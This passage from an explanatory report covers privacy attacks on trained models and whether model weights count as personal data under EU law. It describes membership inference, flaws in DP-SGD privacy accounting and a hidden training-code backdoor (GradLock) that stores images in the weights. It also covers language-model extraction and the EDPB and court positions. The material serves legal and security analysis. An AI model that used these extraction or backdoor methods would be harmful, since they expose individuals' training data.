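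SELENA fails on duplicates because a teacher that never saw one copy may have trained on the other. HAMP would be even weaker after a leak, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the step that randomises its scores. For self-supervised learning, direct access to the feature extractor roughly tripled the standard attack's success across the whole dataset.

DP-SGD protected training data better than all five defences, even with an ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee. At similar accuracy, the attacks found at least 5.5 times as many canaries with the other defences as with DP-SGD. Clipping may explain much of this, since it limits the influence of unusual images whatever the noise level. SELENA and DFKD reached 92–93% accuracy, slightly higher than the best DP-SGD model, but DP-SGD also stopped giving reasonable protection when the researchers pushed it to about 92%.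 They tested only CIFAR-10, so the ranking could differ on other datasets.

### Where the guarantee fails

The reported ε may be wrong. The usual calculation assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record is independently drawn at random for each batch. Most software instead shuffles the data and works through it in order, because random draws from a huge dataset are slow. Developers have often trained with shuffling but reported the ε for Poisson sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two methods can give substantially different privacy guarantees. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) tested models trained with shuffling and found that their reported guarantees overstated privacy by up to 4 times, or up to 10 times with common variations of shuffling. If a reported ε of 2 were really 8, the guarantee would place almost no limit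 on membership inference.

*Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) states that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had used Poisson sampling to train on a massive dataset. VaultGemma has since done so, using a version that pads or trims each batch to a fixed size and privacy accounting that matches this version. Its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, is not private, and the privacy guarantee does not cover it.

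A differential privacy guarantee also does not protect training data if the training code secretly copies that data into the weights. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, built such an attack, GradLock, and hid it in what looked like an ordinary open-source training tool. Before training starts, the code scales down the pixel values of some training images and writes them into the network's final layers. For example, a pixel value of 0.5 becomes a weight of 0.005. It then sets the gradients of those weights to zero so that training never changes them, while the rest of the network learns to compensate for them. Anyone who knows where the pixels are stored and how they were scaled can read the images from the released weights.

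The researchers hid 100 images in each network with little loss of accuracy, and recovered nearly perfect copies in under a second. The images were still recognisable after 8-bit rounding, after 30% of the weights were pruned, and after further training. Reordering the neurons before release might keep the attacker from finding where the images are stored.

Kim and colleagues assume that the victim doesn't use differential privacy. Noise from a trusted implementation of DP-SGD might blur the stored pixels, but an attacker who controls the whole training program could add no noise to those weights and still report a small ε. Kim and colleagues also gave the tool to 30 final-year software students with limited knowledge of deep learning. Five tried to inspect the code, and one found the malicious part with help from a language model.

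## Whether a set of weights counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It covers a developer who collects such data and trains a model on it. Whether it also covers the trained weights depends largely on what someone could learn from them about particular people, so the attacks described in earlier sections are evidence on this legal question.

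If the weights are personal data, a developer needs a legal basis for selling or publishing them. A theft would be a personal data breach, which the developer must report to the authorities within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the developer must also tell the people affected. Anyone whose data is in the weights could ask the developer to disclose or erase it. If the weights are anonymous, none of this applies to the model itself, though the GDPR still covers the training data and any personal information in the model's answers.

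### Weights as pseudonymised data

In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argue that a model may be personal data if attackers can partly reverse its training. They compare such a model to pseudonymised data, which the GDPR treats as personal data even though it can be linked to people only with a separate key. Suppose a clinic trains a model on patients' ages, addresses and genetic markers, and an insurer has a list of the same people's ages and addresses. If the insurer can use the list and the model to work out the markers, the model corresponds to the pseudonymised records and the list to the key.

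The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2016 *Breyer* judgment that data can be personal even if someone else has the information needed to identify the person, so the model and that information don't have to be held by the same party. Veale and colleagues argue that membership of a training set is also personal data, because the court has interpreted the words "any information" in the legal definition very broadly. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, contain some of their training records, so no attack is needed to recover those records.

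Veale and colleagues also considered what rights people would have if a model counted as personal data. A person probably couldn't demand a copy of the whole model, since that might expose everyone else in it, but a company that receives such a model might have to publish where it came from. Erasure would mean retraining or altering the model, and removing one person would often change its behaviour very little. The right to object is harder to apply because every query draws on the whole training set, so one person's objection could in theory block all use of the model. Veale and colleagues consider that outcome disproportionate. They also find it "disconnected and arbitrary" that people's rights should depend on a security flaw, and they knew of no such attacks outside research.

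### The case that language models store no personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority reached the opposite conclusion about language models in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), mainly because of how they break text into tokens. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, German for "effort"). The authority considers this a fact about language, not about Mia Müller. It contrasts tokens with the identifiers that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as vehicle identification numbers, each of which identifies one car and, through it, an owner.

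This argument is weak, because a text file also stores a name as separate letters, none of which is about anyone. Weights should be judged by whether the stored numbers together lead back to information about a person. Language models can hold long passages this way. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, reproduced almost all of a novel from its opening words. Because the GDPR protects each person, a single recoverable record could be enough to make the weights personal data, even though the authority is right that nobody can reconstruct a whole training set from a model.

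The authority's second argument is stronger. Under *Breyer*, a way of identifying someone doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate effort. The authority thinks both may be true of extraction attacks. They take expertise, the attacker needs the original training data to confirm the results, and bypassing a model's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. The authority dismisses one attack's published cost of $200 because it covers only the queries, not the skilled work or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Researchers have since extracted most of a *Harry Potter* book from a commercial chatbot for $2.44. But a famous novel appears many times in the training data, unlike most people's details, so the argument about effort is still somewhat persuasive.

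On this view, storing a language model on a server isn't processing personal data. People can demand access, correction or erasure only for the system's inputs and outputs. A company may also use a model that its developer trained unlawfully. The Hamburg authority still advises companies to guard against extraction.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a position between these two in December 2024. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal them. A model is anonymous only if two things are both "insignificant" for every person in the training data:

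- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone could obtain them through queries, on purpose or by accident.

According to a presentation on the opinion by the EDPB's secretariat, a model is anonymous only if it is "very unlikely" that anyone could obtain personal data from it, EDPB (2025). National authorities have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on cost, time, the available technology and what else an attacker might know. Some models cannot count as anonymous, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

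An average attack success rate can't show that a model is anonymous, because the test for anonymity applies to each person, including the most exposed. The resources an attack requires also matter. Customers may have no realistic chance of obtaining a memorised passage through queries, while someone with the weights can still detect it. The EDPB includes "probabilistic" extraction in the test and names membership inference as a risk.

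The EDPB asks authorities to look at how developers have tested their models, but warns that surviving known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Differential privacy, which the EDPB singles out, is better evidence because it limits every attack, provided that ε is small and the training code is correct. The EDPB also lists regularisation and the ratio of training data to parameters as evidence, but both are less reliable than they look. Weight decay can make training images easier to reconstruct, and a model with few parameters relative to its training data can still memorise particular passages.

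Developers also have to document all this. If an authority can't confirm from the evidence that the developer took effective measures, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rules without extracting anything itself.

### The same model before and after a leak

Suppose a company fine-tunes a public language model on hospital letters and sells access through an API. The API returns only text, filters out diagnoses of named patients and allows each customer 1,000 queries a day. The model gives the correct diagnosis in one answer out of 100,000 when asked about one patient. Even without the filter, a customer would need about 230,000 queries, or 230 days, for a 90% chance of seeing the correct diagnosis at least once, and couldn't tell it apart from the wrong answers.

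Suppose someone fine-tunes a public language model on letters about patients, and the fine-tuned weights leak. Anyone who has them can calculate in minutes the probability that the fine-tuned model and the original each assign to 500 possible diagnoses for a particular patient. If fine-tuning made one diagnosis 100 times as probable and hardly changed the others, that is good evidence that the letters contained that diagnosis for the patient.

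| What the EDPB's test considers | Behind the API | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Who might try | Customers, whom the company can limit or ban | Anyone with a copy |
| Cost of many attempts | Fees and query limits | The attacker's own computing |
| Filters and refusals | Make extraction less likely | The attacker can remove them |
| Exact probabilities | Hidden | Available for any text |
| Differential privacy, if the company used it | Limits what anyone can learn | Limits it just as much |

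An authority could reasonably decide that the likelihood of extraction was insignificant through the API but not after the leak. Even before the leak, though, the EDPB wants authorities to consider direct access to the model as well, including by "unintended third parties", and the company's own staff have such access from the start. The EDPB accepts that a model open only to employees may need less testing than a public one, but the company still has to show either that the weights would reveal very little or that nobody is reasonably likely to obtain and attack them.

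If the company's case for anonymity rests only on its good security, a leak can turn an anonymous model into personal data. The company might then argue that the theft wasn't a personal data breach, because the weights weren't personal data when the thief took them. That would be risky, because the theft itself suggests that disclosure was likely enough to matter. Veale and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a company passes on a model without a legal basis and someone then inverts it. They think this would probably count as a breach.

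The *Breyer* rule on prohibited means could also decide whether stolen weights are personal data. If illegal attacks never count, weights that only a thief can examine might remain anonymous however much they reveal. The EDPB's instruction to consider unintended disclosure supports the opposite conclusion. The same questions would arise for weights an attacker recovered through queries or power measurements, because the test concerns what someone can obtain from a model, regardless of where the copy came from.

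A leak can also undo the erasure of personal data. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, consulted on language models in 2025. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), written by two BfDI officials, summarises the 30 responses. Asked how to handle requests for access, correction or erasure, 76% favoured measures outside the model's weights, such as output filters. Filters leave the person's data in the weights, where anyone with a leaked copy could look for it. Retraining without the data is more effective but expensive, and if both the old and new weights leak, an attacker may be able to reconstruct the deleted record by comparing them.

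### What had changed by late 2026

In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified when pseudonymised data count as personal data (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors, then sent some of them in pseudonymised form to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that such data are not personal data for everyone in every case, because a recipient may have no way to identify who wrote the comments. But the agency still had to tell people that it would pass on their comments, because that duty depends on what the agency itself knew when it collected them. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data identically to the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements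 and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

If weights are like pseudonymised data, the same file could be personal data for the developer, who has the training records, and anonymous for a company that downloads it and can't identify anyone. This fits the EDPB's case-by-case approach. The comparison works less well for language models, because the training text often names the person, so an attacker needs no separate key. The law firm VISCHER, in *Language models with and without personal data*, treats the prompt as the key and asks, for each application, whether someone is reasonably likely to use that prompt, but anyone can try any prompt once the weights are public.

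The European Commission wanted to go further than the court, and in November 2025 it proposed changing the GDPR so that information would not necessarily be personal data even if it could be used to identify someone. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor objected, and that the member states' position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states want new rules on pseudonymisation instead. They would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", but people would have a right to object. The existing definition still applies, because the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027 and negotiations will follow.

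Not all German authorities share Hamburg's view. When it opened its consultation, the BfDI (2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. One sixth of respondents said language models are always anonymous, which Bortnikov and Gosten note contradicts the EDPB's opinion. Another sixth said they are never anonymous, and the other two thirds wanted to judge each case by its risks.

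The answer also affects companies that deploy models they didn't train. Under the EDPB's opinion, if such a model still contains personal data, the company should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training doesn't affect the lawfulness of its later use.

### Copies in copyright law

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases and reached different answers in two rulings from November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The Munich Regional Court held that the models' parameters contained copies of the lyrics, since simple prompts could extract them. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store Getty's photographs. Getty took its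 case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Munich court's reasoning resembles the EDPB's, since both consider what someone can extract from the model. But neither decides whether weights are personal data, because a model can reveal something about a person, such as their presence in the training set, without containing a copy of any training data.
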